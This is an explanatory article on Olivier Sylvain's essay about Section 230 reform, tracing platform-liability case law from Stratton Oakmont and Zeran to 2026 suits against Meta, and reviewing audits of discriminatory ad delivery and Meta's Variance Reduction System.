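# Olivier Sylvain's "Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform"

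## Section 230 and the essay's starting point

*Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform* is an essay by Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, published in the Yale Law Journal Forum on 16 November 2021. Section 230 is the 1996 US statute (47 U.S.C. § 230) that protects online services from most liability for hosting or removing what others post. Sylvain wants Congress to narrow this protection. He argues that the social media companies it covers are advertising businesses whose automated systems shape what people see, and that the resulting harms fall hardest on consumers and historically marginalized groups.

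By the time the essay came out, Sylvain was also a senior adviser to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. He wrote most of it before the appointment and states in his author's note that he was not speaking for the agency, but he remarks in a footnote that the FTC would be the obvious body to take on the work his reform would create. He also discloses that he had been a consultant in one of five advertising-related civil-rights cases that Facebook settled in 2019.

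### From a libel suit to a statute

Section 230 grew out of a problem in defamation law. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Bulletin, explains that before 1996, a company that passed on somebody else's libel faced one of two rules. A publisher, such as a newspaper, could be liable without knowing that the statement was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. Early online services did not clearly fit either category. In 1991, a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review the content of the forum at issue.

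Its competitor Prodigy, which had at least two million subscribers, did review content and advertised this, selling itself as the family-oriented network. On its "Money Talk" bulletin board, an unidentified user accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud and called it a "cult of brokers". The firm sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), decided that May, New York trial judge Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. It argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day by hand. Ain answered that Prodigy had chosen editorial control for the commercial benefits and had to accept the resulting liability.

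The decision gave every other service a perverse incentive to leave its boards unmoderated, because a company that moderated risked liability for whatever it missed, while one that didn't could expect the more lenient treatment given to a bookshop. Ain anticipated this objection and thought the market would solve the problem, since customers who wanted a cleaner service would presumably pay enough to cover the extra legal risk.

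Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted a bill to undo the ruling and encourage services to moderate voluntarily. In the Senate, James Exon was sponsoring criminal penalties for knowingly sending "indecent" material to minors. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate texts put both proposals into the Communications Decency Act, for reasons that remain unclear. The Supreme Court struck down the criminal provisions in 1997 but left Section 230 in place. Much of the later argument stems from whether one reads the surviving text as a charter for free speech online, which is roughly what Cox and Wyden wanted, or as part of a law for cleaning up the internet.

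Subsection (c)(1) of Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, forbids courts to treat an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The term covers what most people now call a platform, an online service that hosts or distributes other people's content. This provision defeats a suit over a post the platform left up. Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects a platform that removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the speech. Subsection (c)(2)(B) covers those who supply others with filtering tools, and hardly anyone litigates it.

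Congress also wrote exceptions into Section 230 for federal criminal prosecution, communications-privacy law and intellectual-property law. Copyright therefore has its own system of notices and takedowns. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which opens platforms to certain civil claims and state prosecutions but preserves their protection for good-faith removal of content. Section 230 has no exception for civil-rights or consumer-protection law, the laws Sylvain is worried about.

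### Zeran and the broad reading

Section 230 was less than two years old when the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave it the interpretation that courts across the country went on to adopt. The case arose from a prank on 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, when somebody used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at a Seattle number, which belonged to Kenneth Zeran, the victim of the prank. He ran a business from home and could not change the number. AOL promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more posts followed. By 30 April Zeran was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and the next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first advertisement on air.

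Zeran sued AOL rather than the anonymous poster. He accepted that Section 230 had abolished publisher liability but argued that it left distributor liability in place, and that AOL was liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote that the amount of material on online services was "staggering" and that no company could screen millions of posts for possible libel. He reasoned that a company facing liability for each post might protect itself by severely limiting what people could post. Lawyers call this danger collateral censorship, in which a platform removes lawful speech because it fears liability for what its users say. In Wilkinson's account, Congress weighed that loss of speech and chose immunity.

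This reasoning works well for a platform that doesn't know what a user has written, but less well for AOL, which did know, so Wilkinson needed further arguments. He relied partly on the statute's text, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher and that a service deciding whether to keep a post up after a complaint is doing a publisher's job. He also argued from incentives. Each complaint would call for an investigation and a quick legal judgment, and because a platform could be liable for leaving a post up but never for taking it down, the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence speech they disliked at no risk to themselves. A platform that looked for bad posts would also acquire more of the knowledge that made it liable, which would bring back the *Stratton Oakmont* problem.

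The essay's starting point also includes the expectation that platforms would moderate voluntarily once they were safe from suit. Wilkinson wrote that Congress meant to remove a disincentive to self-regulation. Sylvain reads the opinion more strongly, as saying that Congress trusted companies to regulate content out of a commercial interest in keeping their customers happy. Wilkinson never says this explicitly, but the inference is reasonable, because removing a disincentive achieves little unless something else makes a company want to moderate, and customer demand was the obvious candidate. (Judge Ain had spelled out the market argument, but he used it to defend liability.) Much of Sylvain's case rests on the reply that a company which sells attention to advertisers may have other interests.

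Whether Wilkinson read the statute correctly is still disputed. Sylvain criticizes Wilkinson for conflating the three protections. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* faults the courts for treating free speech as Congress's overriding purpose when the surrounding Act was plainly concerned with indecency, and notes that Congress could have overruled *Stratton Oakmont* with a much narrower text. But Cox and Wyden have both said that Wilkinson read it correctly, though two sponsors cannot speak for all of Congress. The Supreme Court could have settled the scope of the immunity in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but it decided the case on other grounds.

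### When a platform loses its immunity

Subsection (c)(1) protects a platform only against liability for content made by someone else, such as posts, listings and advertisements. The statute defines the maker of content broadly, as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for its creation or development. A platform can therefore lose its protection by helping to create or develop the content, but it is hard to say how much involvement is enough.

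The leading answer came in 2008 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A fair housing organisation had sued Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing. Sylvain explains the decision in *Discriminatory Designs on User Data*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2018. Roommates.com made subscribers state preferences from a drop-down menu that included gender, sexual orientation and family status. It also gave them a blank box for other comments, which some used to ask for a white roommate or to rule out Black Muslims.

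The court held that Roommates.com had no immunity for the menu, because it had required people to express preferences of a kind that fair housing law forbids. The site kept its immunity for the box, although the comments there were uglier, because it had merely displayed what users chose to write. The ruling produced the material contribution test, under which a platform loses immunity only if it helped make the content unlawful. A platform does not meet that test just by inviting people to write and publishing the result. In the same year, another appeals court held Craigslist immune for openly discriminatory housing advertisements, since the site had neither written them nor induced anyone else to. The judges added that Congress would have said so if it had wanted an exception for fair housing law.

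Discussions of the test tend to leave out how the Roommates.com case ended. After the 2008 ruling, the trial judge found that the company had broken the law and ordered it to stop asking the questions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Roommate-finder doesn’t facilitate discrimination, court rules*. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2012. According to the case summary in Willamette Law Online, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012), the judges concluded that legislators had never meant housing-discrimination law to govern whom people choose to live with. The best-known defendant to lose its immunity therefore still won its case. Section 230 determines whether a court may consider if a platform broke some other law, and a platform without immunity may still have a good defense.

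### Why the timing of dismissal matters

Most platforms never have to give that answer. A defendant in an American civil suit can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A suit must survive this motion to reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, including internal records. Sylvain writes that most courts resolve Section 230 disputes before discovery, and he supports this with examples rather than a count. He points out that nothing in the statute expressly requires courts to do this.

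The material contribution test poses a particular difficulty for plaintiffs because it depends on what the platform did, and the best evidence of that is in the platform's own code and records. A plaintiff who suspects that a recommendation system did more than pass a post along must describe a system she has never seen. If her description falls short, the judge dismisses the suit, and neither she nor the public learns how the system worked.

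The two founding cases were decided on different amounts of evidence. When Ain ruled against Prodigy, he had testimony from the company's managers, details of its screening software and a 28-page manual for Board Leaders, and Prodigy still argued that he should wait for a full record. Zeran lost on the pleadings, the written claims and answers that open a lawsuit. The pleadings were enough to decide what a bulletin board had done with a T-shirt advertisement, but they are a weaker basis for judging a system that selects posts separately for each user.

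Defenders of Section 230 regard early dismissal as one of its main benefits, and they have a point. A small forum that would eventually win may be unable to pay for discovery, and an immunity that applied only after discovery would help it much less. Roommates.com spent four years after the 2008 ruling establishing that it had done nothing illegal. Sylvain accepts that some defendants would turn out not to be liable, but he thinks the loss of scrutiny is the greater harm, especially with the largest companies, which work hard to keep their systems out of view.

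### From the courts to Congress

Sylvain had already made much of this case in *Discriminatory Designs on User Data*. He argued there that Airbnb made it easy for hosts to turn guests away by race, because it required real names and encouraged photographs, and that Facebook sorted its users into categories that advertisers could exclude. He looked mainly to judges for a remedy. He thought they should examine how a platform's design enables harm, and that *Roommates.com* showed they could do so without new statutory language, at least where the user interface itself enabled the illegal conduct. He added that new language "could help", and suggested an explicit exception for civil-rights violations. David Pozen, the Columbia law professor who wrote the introduction to the earlier essay and its replies for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observed that Sylvain had not detailed the rule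 he wanted. In one of those replies, the legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed amending the statute to make immunity depend on reasonable care.

In the 2021 essay, Sylvain argues that Congress should lead the reform of Section 230. Judges had by then begun to look at design much as he had asked, and he welcomes this, but he now holds that "a court-centered approach to reforming Section 230 will not suffice" because courts cannot legislate and the statute's language is plain. The second reason is hard to reconcile with his complaint that courts have read the statute more broadly than they had to, since courts can correct a misreading. His better argument is that Congress designed this protection for the services of 1996 and should be the one to revise it for very different companies.

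In Part I, Sylvain describes the social media market and argues that hosting speech is incidental to the business of holding attention for advertisers. In Part II, he sets out the free-market defence of Section 230 and the legal doctrine that, in his view, discourages moderation. Part III covers how courts have started to examine platform design, and Part IV covers how unequally the harm is spread and what Congress should do about it.

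## Platform realism: treating platforms as designers, not conduits

The phrase "platform realism" is in the essay's title and heads Part I, but Sylvain never defines it. Readers have to piece the idea together from his argument. It amounts to the view that law should treat platforms as businesses that design systems to hold attention for advertisers, not as neutral conduits for speech. He seems to rest it on four premises:

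1. Social media companies host speech mainly as a means of holding users' attention and collecting their data for advertisers.
2. To that end, their automated systems solicit, sort, deliver and amplify what users post.
3. Section 230 spares the companies the legal cost of harmful designs, and so discourages them from moderating.
4. Pressure from users and advertisers produces small fixes, but not enough of them.

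If all four hold, courts and legislators should judge a platform by its designs, even when someone else wrote the post.

The premise about advertising concerns the companies' priorities more than their sincerity. Sylvain grants that many of them earnestly believed in free expression, and that they have a long-term reason to play down material that offends most of their users. But he thinks they are largely indifferent to what holds people's attention. He says that the platforms were not in league with the rioters who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 but supplied the kindling. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave supporting testimony at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. He said that Meta consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay and Chan, 2026,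 *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

The advertising premise matters less to the legal argument than the title suggests, though. Sylvain welcomes the court defeats of home-rental sites, which had to obey local registration laws, and of Amazon, which several courts treated as a seller of other firms' defective goods. Neither business depends mainly on selling attention to advertisers. The judges looked at what each company did, and its source of revenue hardly mattered. The advertising model may explain why a company would choose a harmful design, which is useful for a legislature to know, but a judge can usually decide the case without considering it.

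### The case for leaving the market alone

Sylvain concedes that defenders of the status quo "stand on good ground" when they say that the market already moderates. He lists recent changes that platforms made although the law did not require them, including labels on misleading posts, "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of toxic material, and warnings that appear before a user posts something offensive. Twitter also changed how it cropped photographs after research suggested that its software favoured white people and focused on women's chests or legs.

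They argue that governments could justify regulating industries in which a few firms controlled a scarce resource, but that almost anyone can publish online. People who want heavy curation can subscribe to Netflix, those who want sexually explicit material kept out can use Instagram, and those who want few rules can try Parler or Gab. Advertisers don't want their brands beside hateful posts and can take their money elsewhere. On this view, legal risk would make developers timid and entrench the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers and moderators. It might also silence unpopular minorities and movements such as #MeToo.

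Sylvain answers that platforms have a much stronger incentive to hold attention than to clean up their content. His evidence is that feeds carried advertisements for far-right militia merchandise while the companies' own policies banned militia content. This shows that the fixes were incomplete, but not how the two incentives compare. His reference to "social costs" suggests a better answer. Variety among services protects people who can choose a different one, but not someone harmed by what another person saw on a service she never used.

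The premise about immunity is the weakest of the four. Sylvain says that Section 230 creates a disincentive to moderate, but the statute protects a platform whether it removes a post or leaves it up. The disincentive came from the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling, which Section 230 overturned. The immunity does remove a penalty for failing to moderate, which is a more modest claim but still an important one. Sylvain also suggests that the immunity partly explains why Silicon Valley wants to hold attention and collect data. This is hard to believe, since radio and television sold their audiences' attention for decades without it. His history of investment is more convincing: after 1996, companies that hosted other people's material had a protection that companies making their own did not, and investors responded accordingly.

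Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, had raised a further difficulty in a 2018 reply to Sylvain, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Hateful or harassing speech is often legal because the First Amendment protects it. Narrowing Section 230 would not make platforms liable for tolerating this protected speech. The immunity can affect a company's incentives only where another law makes the underlying conduct wrongful.

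### Neutrality and the First Amendment

Keller's main objection to Sylvain's earlier essay, *Discriminatory Designs on User Data*, concerned sorting. Sylvain had suggested there that platforms should lose protection when they use software to curate content and thereby enable illegal conduct. One justification for such a rule is that a platform that curates is no longer neutral. Keller replied that neutrality has no stable meaning. Europe's highest court protects only "passive" hosts, yet it protected Google for advertisements that the company ranks partly by payment. A forum about knitting is hardly neutral about its subject, and a search engine offers nothing except ranking. She credited the law professor Eric Goldman with the underlying point that every ordering of posts, even an alphabetical or chronological one, puts some above others.

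This objection defeats any rule under which sorting alone ends the immunity. It is weaker against the 2021 essay, which proposes removing the immunity where a design produces outcomes that conflict with consumer-protection or civil-rights law. Every car needs a fuel tank, and a court can still ask whether the manufacturer put it in a sensible place. But because nearly all platforms make design choices, showing that a platform is not a conduit cannot settle a case. A court needs some further reason to hold the company liable for a particular choice.

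If ranking is a choice about speech, the Constitution may protect it as speech. Sylvain anticipated this objection and placed it within what scholars call the "New Lochner", after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court used freedom of contract to strike down a limit on working hours. These scholars argue that courts now use free speech in much the same way, to shield ordinary commerce from regulation. The comparison is a warning about where the argument could lead, but it doesn't show that ranking isn't speech.

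The Supreme Court strengthened the objection in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate content. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform, like a newspaper editor, engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. She left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, suggested that the answer might differ for an algorithm that simply shows users what it predicts they will like.

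*Moody* left open whether one kind of feed counts as expression, and that kind looks a lot like the one Sylvain describes. If he is right that the companies care about attention and very little about content, the argument that their feeds are expression is relatively weak. But real feeds are mixed. Facebook, for example, ranks posts by predicted engagement and also demotes some under its own rules, and *Moody* gives courts no method for separating the two.

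### Three hard cases

The essay's most difficult case for the law as it stood is *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision. Ultimate Software had run the Experience Project, a site that connected anonymous users who typed in a shared interest, such as "I like dogs". Wesley Greer used it to look for heroin. The site's automated system emailed him a notification, he bought heroin from another user, and he died because it contained fentanyl. His mother sued. The court held that the site's recommendations and notifications merely helped users communicate and did not make the content unlawful, so the site kept its immunity.

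Sylvain compares the site to the Vessel, a sixteen-storey climbable structure in Manhattan with waist-high guardrails, which its developers closed in January 2021 after a third young person jumped to their death. He argues that a feature that seems harmless can be predictably dangerous. That is true, but whether the company should have foreseen the harm is not the only question. The Vessel's height and low barriers made it dangerous whatever visitors said to one another, whereas the notification was dangerous because of what another user was offering. The Ninth Circuit also held that Ultimate Software owed Greer no legal duty, since features that treated all content alike had not created the risk, so his mother would probably have lost even without Section 230.

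In *Force v. Facebook*, decided the same year, victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook had helped the group by suggesting friends and content to its supporters. The Second Circuit dismissed the suit. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, reasoning that a friend suggestion is Facebook's own message about who should know whom, and that creating real connections between people is more than publishing. Sylvain calls this opinion an inflection point. It was not binding, and its reasoning is broad, because almost any recommendation implies that the user might like something.

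*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the narrower and stronger precedent. Snapchat offered a "Speed Filter" that let users display their speed over a photograph or video. According to the complaint, Snap knew that some users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. A passenger allegedly opened the app to record the car's speed shortly before the car ran off the road at 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. The parents of two of the car's occupants sued over the filter's design. Their claim did not depend on the content of any message or on anyone having received one, and the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed.

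The Ninth Circuit currently distinguishes design claims from content claims by asking what the legal duty would require the company to do, a test it restated in its August 2026 opinion in *California v. Meta*, available on FindLaw. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty would require the company to monitor what other people post. Snap could remove its filter without reading anything, but the Experience Project could have protected Greer only by finding out which posts concerned heroin or by switching off notifications for everybody.

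That last possibility is a problem for the test, because nearly every feature has some crude fix that involves no monitoring. It also helps to ask whether the complaint would still stand if all the content were harmless. Nobody would sue over a notification about dogs, but a parent might well sue over an endless feed of dance clips that keeps a child awake until 3 a.m. This is why *Lemmon* leads more naturally to suits over compulsive use than to suits over extremism or drugs.

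### Recommendations and addiction in court

The Supreme Court could have ruled on how Section 230 applies to recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but it did not interpret the statute. The family of a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015 had sued, arguing that YouTube recommended the group's videos. In a companion case against Twitter, the justices held that similar allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism under federal law, and they sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court on that basis.

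The appeals courts then split. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit considered the death of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who tried a "Blackout Challenge" after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of people choking themselves. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, it is not information provided by someone else, and Section 230 doesn't cover it. They stressed that Anderson had not searched for the video, which distinguishes her from Greer. The Fourth Circuit, which decided *Zeran*, reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist had murdered the plaintiff's father and eight other people at a church in Charleston, and she alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the killer. The court held that Section 230 protects decisions about which posts to show to whom, because making those decisions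 is what publishers do.

Under *Anderson*, a platform appears to weaken its claim to immunity when it claims its feed as its own speech. In 2025, however, a New York appeals court gave platforms both protections. Survivors and relatives of those killed in the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting had sued several platforms over the gunman's radicalization. Goldman recounts in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that a 3–2 majority held that Section 230 and the First Amendment each defeated the claims. On this reasoning, Section 230 protects a feed if it is made of other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects it if it is the company's own. The case has gone to New York's highest court, where the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published Keller's reply, filed a brief in July 2026, according to its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) page.

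Plaintiffs who sue over compulsive use have done better. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said her addiction to social media had damaged her mental health. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) put her award at $3 million, excluding punitive damages. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

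An addictive feed does depend on third-party content, but if that were enough for immunity, Section 230 would cover every feature of every platform that displays users' posts. Sylvain notes that judges in the home-rental cases had already rejected the idea that a company is immune merely because the claim would not exist without third-party content.

Massachusetts's highest court took a similar view on 10 April 2026. The state had sued Meta over Instagram features that allegedly exploit young users' "neurological vulnerability to social media addiction" (quoted in Mondaq's *In Massachusetts Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*). The court refused to dismiss the suit because the alleged harm came from Meta's design of the platform, not from the information published on it, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).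 The ruling let the suit go ahead, but the state still had to prove its case.

### Immunity from suit, or a defence to liability?

The Ninth Circuit's decision of 10 August 2026 was not another ruling on design, though it is easily mistaken for one. It arose from thousands of suits against Meta and other companies before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal trial judge in Oakland. She reviewed the challenged features one by one, held that Section 230 barred some claims, and let others proceed. Meta immediately appealed the parts it had lost.

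Federal litigants normally get one appeal, after final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that cannot wait, such as the denial of a right not to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 grants such a right, relying on a clause providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, whose opinion is on FindLaw, read the clause as an ordinary statement that federal law overrides contrary state law. She wrote that Congress says so when it wants to spare defendants a trial, as it did in an antitrust statute that frees certain defendants from "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". Section 230 is therefore a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

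The court dismissed the appeal without deciding whether Section 230 protects any of the features. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), from a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, makes the same point. Trial judges can still dismiss cases under Section 230 before discovery, and Gonzalez Rogers had said she might revisit the claims she let through. Under the ruling, a platform that asks for dismissal and loses must go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal, unless the trial judge and the appeals court agree to an earlier appeal. Meta had sought that permission once in this litigation, and Gonzalez Rogers refused.

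Defenders of Section 230 regard this as a serious loss. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that both small and large services will find it harder to end suits early. EFF also objects that the full Ninth Circuit said in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Nguyen cited *Roommates.com* on other points but did not address that passage. The passage is good evidence of the immunity's purpose, though the judges were not deciding when a defendant may appeal.

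Massachusetts's high court had done the opposite on both points, allowing Meta an early appeal and then rejecting its Section 230 defence on the merits.

Eight days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland. The trial ended without a verdict on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The agreement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. Most of the terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) concern design. Users under 18 would face a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. They would no longer see like counts, and could choose a feed not personalized by an algorithm. An independent auditor would check compliance.

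The settlement may also keep the Supreme Court out of the dispute for a while. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported on 14 August that Meta had asked the justices to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar suit proceed. Nevada then joined the settlement.

The terms support Sylvain's view of the market better than anything in his essay. Meta accepted limits on its young users' time only after years of litigation, and even then it worried about its competitors. Ortutay and Chan report that, by Meta's account, the states will receive 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features, including a one-hour daily limit, and pay the same amount between them. A company that competes for attention has good reason not to limit its users' time unless its competitors do the same.

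## Informational inequality: who bears the harm

The states' suit against Meta concerned features that could harm almost any young user. Part IV of the essay covers harms that fall much more heavily on some groups than on others, which Sylvain calls informational inequality. He again gives no formal definition, but writes that informational harms "spread unevenly across politically or culturally salient groups". The term covers both harmful content that reaches some groups more than others and useful information and offers that reach them less. Sylvain traces the pattern to wider social inequality, which seemingly neutral software can reproduce. In an example he takes from Safiya Noble's work on search engines, a Google search for "black girls" was likely to return sexualized or debasing results until Google corrected the problem, while results for "white girls" tended to be less degrading.

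The essay does not distinguish between three kinds of harm that the law treats very differently. The first is harmful content aimed at a group, such as the false and misleading claims that political operatives sent to Black and Latino voters before the 2020 election. The second is useful information reaching less of a group. In March 2021 the news site The Markup reported that official COVID-19 information was reaching fewer Black people on Facebook, and Sylvain adds that every other racial group saw significantly more of it. The third is exclusion from offers of jobs, housing or credit.

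Only the exclusion from offers is clearly unlawful. Federal civil-rights statutes forbid discriminatory advertising in hiring, housing and consumer finance, and Sylvain points out that they bind offline intermediaries as well as advertisers. The law restricts falsehoods much less. States can ban lies about when and where to vote, but Sylvain accepts that such rules probably don't cover false campaign claims or dangerous medical advice from laypeople. Platforms would have no duty to remove that material even after his reform. He calls the stakes of the COVID-19 notices potentially "life-or-death" but names no law that Facebook broke. His proposal therefore mostly wouldn't cover his most alarming examples, and the case for it rests on jobs, housing and credit.

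### Targeting, delivery and proxies

In restrictive targeting, an advertiser uses the platform's own tools to exclude a group from seeing an advertisement. In skewed delivery, the advertiser excludes no one, but a group can still miss the advertisement because the platform's system shows it unevenly. In an example that the California Court of Appeal took from the complaint in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), an advertiser selects an audience of 500,000 people but pays for only 50,000 showings, so Facebook has to decide who gets them.

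Meta uses auctions to decide which advertisements each user sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that each advertisement's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will click or take some other desired action, plus a rating of the advertisement's quality. If the system predicts that men are more likely to click on an advertisement for truck drivers, the advertisement will tend to win more auctions for men, even if the employer wanted to reach everyone. A fixed budget also reaches fewer women when other advertisers pay more to reach them.

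Some of the evidence Sylvain presents under the heading "Discriminatory Restrictive Targeting" concerns skewed delivery instead. The distinction matters in court because a platform can blame the advertiser for restrictive targeting.

Neither practice is visible to the people it excludes. Many platforms tell a user why she is seeing an advertisement, but not which advertisements she wasn't shown. Samantha Liapes, the plaintiff in the California case, had to learn from someone else that she had missed several insurance offers. Rosemarie Vargas, who sued Facebook over housing advertisements, became suspicious when she sat beside a white friend, ran the same search and got fewer results. Most people will never make that comparison, so the evidence has come largely from journalists and academics who buy advertisements or collect users' feeds.

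Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other data can stand in for them. In his 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sylvain described Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories, which recorded cultural interests rather than race but predicted race well enough for landlords to exclude minorities. Software can find such proxies without anyone naming a category, by combining thousands of innocuous details such as food tastes. Sylvain would therefore judge a system by its outcomes. This resembles the legal idea of disparate impact, which is when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact as a basis for suits under the Fair Housing Act.

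An outcome rule needs a benchmark, and the essay doesn't supply one, although Sylvain calls the solutions "straightforward". For a nursing job advertisement, the benchmark could be reaching men and women equally, in proportion to their use of the site, or in proportion to the number qualified.

### From journalism to audits

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in October 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. (Sylvain's text credits Politico, but his notes cite ProPublica.) Facebook promised to end the practice and later required advertisers to certify that they obeyed civil-rights law, yet reports of abuse continued. In March 2019 it settled five cases, including one in which Sylvain had been a consultant. According to MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads*, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from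 targeting by age, gender, ZIP code or ethnic affinity.

The settlement dealt mainly with restrictive targeting, and did not end it. The Markup found in April 2021 that credit-card companies were still targeting by age. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to examine delivery, meaning which people the platform shows an advertisement to. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a method of running paired advertisements that separates the platform's choices from the advertiser's, and found that delivery was skewed by gender and race. In a 2021 audit, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann ran advertisements for different jobs to the same audience at the same time, to see which people the algorithm favoured for each. They found skew that may violate employment law. Sapiezynski and others also audited Facebook's tools for finding people who resemble an advertiser's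 existing customers, and found that the tools were still demographically biased after the 2019 settlement.

These audits support Sylvain's argument about inputs because the skew appeared even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. They don't show that every difference in delivery is illegal. Outsiders also cannot tell which part of the system produced the skew.

### The 2022 settlement and what it changed

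The federal government challenged both practices in June 2022. It alleged that Meta had encouraged housing advertisers to target users by features such as race, religion and sex (Reuters, 2022). The Department of Justice also objected to the algorithms that determine who receives housing advertisements. It announced a settlement on the day it sued, so no judge ruled on whether Section 230 protected Meta. The company denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty. It also agreed to drop one of its audience-matching tools for housing and to build the Variance Reduction System, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page.

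The system compares two sets of shares. The baseline is each group's share of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to people who fit the advertiser's criteria. Meta then works out each group's share of the showings of the particular housing advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |baseline share − delivered share|

If men make up 50% of the baseline but receive 40% of the showings, and women receive 60%, the variance is 10%, because one showing in ten would have to move from women to men to close the gap. When a gap opens, the system adjusts the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, and by race for 81% of them.

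Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. A blanket ban on using racial data would make this kind of correction very difficult.

To test the system, Imana, Shen and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and gender, and each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance exceeded 10% without the system and fell below 10% with it. Variance by gender was already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so the system had less to correct.

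The researchers had no access to Meta's real baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements that the system was running on. This makes the system look somewhat better than it may be. The raw shares are more convincing. Without the system, 60–65% of the hair-product advertisement's showings went to Black users, compared with 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as housing.

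When they labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, the share was 55–60%. Meta had extended the system to those categories voluntarily, with no binding targets. The test covered only one advertisement and three audiences, but the result fits Sylvain's claim that companies do less when courts can't require more of them.

On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with the correction system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less, so the system reduced inequality partly by showing it to fewer people. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did.

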